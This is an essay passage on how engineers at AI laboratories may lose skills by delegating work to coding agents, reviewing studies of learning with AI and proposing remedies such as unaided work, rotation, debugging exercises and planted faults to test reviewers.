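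People with no background in the work may learn very little by doing it with AI. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their skills. Those consultants did better on the tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions afterwards, when they no longer had ChatGPT. So a manager who produces a working evaluation with an agent's help hasn't shown that they could check one.

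A three-month experiment with patent lawyers comes closer to testing review. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which some of 133 lawyers were randomly assigned an AI drafting tool. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the drafts they wrote with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better than the control group's after ten days and 0.38 better after 90. On day 90, all the lawyers also reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than senior lawyers who hadn't, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Experienced reviewers may therefore learn from working with AI, which counts against the simplest version of the worry that using AI erodes skill.

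The result for juniors is much less certain. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), counts 24 juniors, only seven of them controls. With groups of 17 and seven, the standard error of the difference is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain or a loss as large as the seniors' gain. Scores also varied more among the juniors who used the tool than among the controls, so it may have helped some and held others back. The juniors' AI-assisted drafts had improved more than the seniors', so a supervisor who saw only the drafts would have been misled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor's warning to young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

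Results from longer programming courses are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students. When exams barred AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as those who hadn't (a difference of −0.06 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). They did much better than the others only when they could use AI in the exam. Shen and Tamkin's participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, whereas students have weeks to learn and a grade to earn. New engineers at a laboratory have a career reason to learn, but they also face deadlines.

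There is also causal evidence that the design of the tool matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on the exam. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who could use AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay did better on later tests taken without it. The gain lasted a week for those who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

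Yao's own study followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and inferred AI use from signs such as more solutions that worked first time. Among those who hadn't reached the elite contests, stronger signs of AI use went with slightly slower improvement, by about 6% of the average gain. Among recent entrants who had qualified for a university contest that bans AI, a larger increase in these signs went with higher team scores. Programmers who are improving also solve more problems at the first attempt, so these correlations can't show how AI affected anyone's skill.

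These studies suggest that newcomers can learn with AI if they keep doing some of the thinking. None followed someone with no engineering experience until that person could reliably find silent faults.

### How a field can lose a skill between generations

A field can lose a skill even if nobody in it gets worse. Suppose 100 engineers at a laboratory learned to write training code by hand, and 15% of those remaining leave each year. After five years, 44 of them are left, and after ten years, 20. If their replacements have only ever directed agents, the laboratory may have nobody who can teach the skill to the next group.

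MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers. The Soviet Union had stolen details of the first American bombs, and Britain had scientists who had helped build them, yet both countries took longer to build a bomb than the original project had. Other things slowed them down, including the need to produce plutonium, but written knowledge was clearly not enough.

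Weapons designers relied on computer programs that only approximated a nuclear explosion, so they had to judge when to believe the results. They learned to do so from older designers and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a limited sense. People could build them again, but this would be more like inventing them than copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought even a ban on testing could cause some of this loss.

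The comparison with machine learning holds best for large training runs. A small run only approximates a large one, and engineers learn how far to trust small runs by seeing large ones turn out differently. Few people lead a large run, and they used to prepare by doing the routine work that agents now do. Robotic surgery is a more recent parallel. According to research Yao cites, it let the expert at the console operate with less help from trainees, so the approved ways of learning stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to practise.

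Machine learning is much easier to learn than weapons design, though. Anyone can train a small model in an afternoon and compare the result with what they expected. Much of the code and research is public, and universities teach the basics. A laboratory that lost the skill could probably rebuild much of it within a few years, except for what people learn only from the largest runs. Some of the lost knowledge would have gone out of date anyway. But the loss may be harder to notice. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its laboratories knew when their designers' experience stopped growing. An AI laboratory has no such date, because it keeps releasing models while its newcomers learn less.

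### Unaided work and rotation

Few AI researchers study how to prevent this. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Most of the remedies therefore come from other fields or from experiments on students.

The simplest safeguard is to have engineers do some work without AI, so that they have to recall what they know and find their own mistakes. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended something similar for pilots. It advised airlines to encourage flying by hand when conditions allow, and warned that constant use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover from trouble. That advice was a precaution, and no trial has shown that an hour of work without AI each week keeps an engineer's skills fresh.

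Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator study had less trouble steering by hand than diagnosing faults, which suggests that it matters which skills people practice. Typing out familiar code may similarly exercise the skill that needs practice least. Working out why a training run went wrong, or predicting the result of an experiment before looking, would be a better use of the time.

Working without AI for half a day a week would take up a tenth of an engineer's working time. Newcomers might need more, and a laboratory might have trouble enforcing it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers got reliable compliance only after they moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Employees may be more conscientious than paid online participants, but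 they also have release deadlines that could push them to use AI.

Under rotation, people would alternate between building and reviewing. A newcomer could write a small evaluation by hand, then spend a month reviewing an agent's changes to it. They would already know why the code looked as it did and what had gone wrong while writing it. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who wrote their own code understood it better. But the Microsoft data on review comments don't clearly show that editing a file makes someone better at reviewing it. Those data describe working engineers, though nobody assigned them to rotate. Rotation would also slow building and take up the time of an experienced colleague who can explain what the newcomer missed.

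### Debugging exercises

Newcomers who work with good agents see few errors, so a teacher can add some on purpose. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this in an introductory programming course with 917 students. Students described a program in English and an AI wrote it. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system prompted the AI for up to five versions with a realistic bug and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. The student could then edit the code or write a new request.

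Students tended to fix the planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than it did after the AI's natural failures. They also said the exercise had made them more careful. But the paper reports only their behavior and opinions, so it doesn't show that they became better at debugging.

The exercise also spared students the hardest part of checking, which is noticing that something is wrong. They knew to expect mistakes and could tell from a failed test when they had one, but a silent fault doesn't cause a test to fail. A laboratory could make a more realistic version from its own past incidents by giving newcomers the code, logs and data from before anyone found the fault. About half the cases should contain no fault, so that people also learn when to approve. Someone who understands the code would have to prepare each case and discuss it afterwards,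 but many newcomers could use the same case.

### Agents that teach

An agent could also teach while it works. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called SHIELD. For each change, the coding agent records what it did, why, what alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other agents pick out the concepts involved and compare them with a record of what the developer already seems to know. If they find a likely gap, they queue a question the developer can answer at any time. A developer who answers poorly gets a short lesson and, later, another question to see whether the lesson worked.

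For example, an agent that had just corrected the average in gradient accumulation might ask the developer why the old code worked when all the texts were the same length. The answer would show whether the developer understood the change. Mehra and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users, but the mathematics tutor that gave hints is some reason to expect that an assistant's design can protect learning.

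The lessons are based on the agent's own account of its work, so they may repeat any mistake the agent made about the problem. Answering is optional, so the busiest developers, who delegate the most, may also be the most likely to ignore the queue.

A person can ask the questions instead. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course that allowed AI but interviewed students about their code. The students' exam scores didn't differ significantly from those of two earlier classes. This is mildly reassuring, but the course had also changed how it used class time, and no comparison group used AI without interviews. Interviews take staff time, and so would testing a laboratory's engineers without letting them use AI.

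### Planted faults

Airports can keep testing the screeners who search bags for weapons, even though real weapons are rare. X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, and the screener finds out straight away whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice at recognising weapons and shows the airport how many they miss.

It also makes weapons less rare, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading code is different from scanning a picture, but someone who has approved 200 good changes in a row may well look less closely at the next.

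To copy the method, a laboratory would add a known fault to a pull request without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer approved it, the system would block the change and show them the fault. This would give reviewers feedback that ordinary review lacks. The classroom experiment with planted bugs doesn't show how well this would work with working engineers.

A planted fault must be harmless even if the block fails, so it could go in a disposable copy of the code or a report that nobody uses for decisions. The laboratory must also keep other agents from building on it. But if planted faults appear only in unimportant files, reviewers may learn to check those files more carefully than the important ones.

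Measuring one person this way takes a long time. A reviewer who gets two planted faults a month sees 24 in a year. If they catch 60%, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 24), or ten percentage points, which is too large to tell a good reviewer from an average one. For the combined results of a team of ten, it falls to about three points, which is small enough to notice a substantial decline from one year to the next. If each planted fault took an hour to review and discuss, all 240 would take the team 240 hours a year. Ranking individuals on so few faults would be unfair, and would give reviewers a reason to reject anything that looked like a test.
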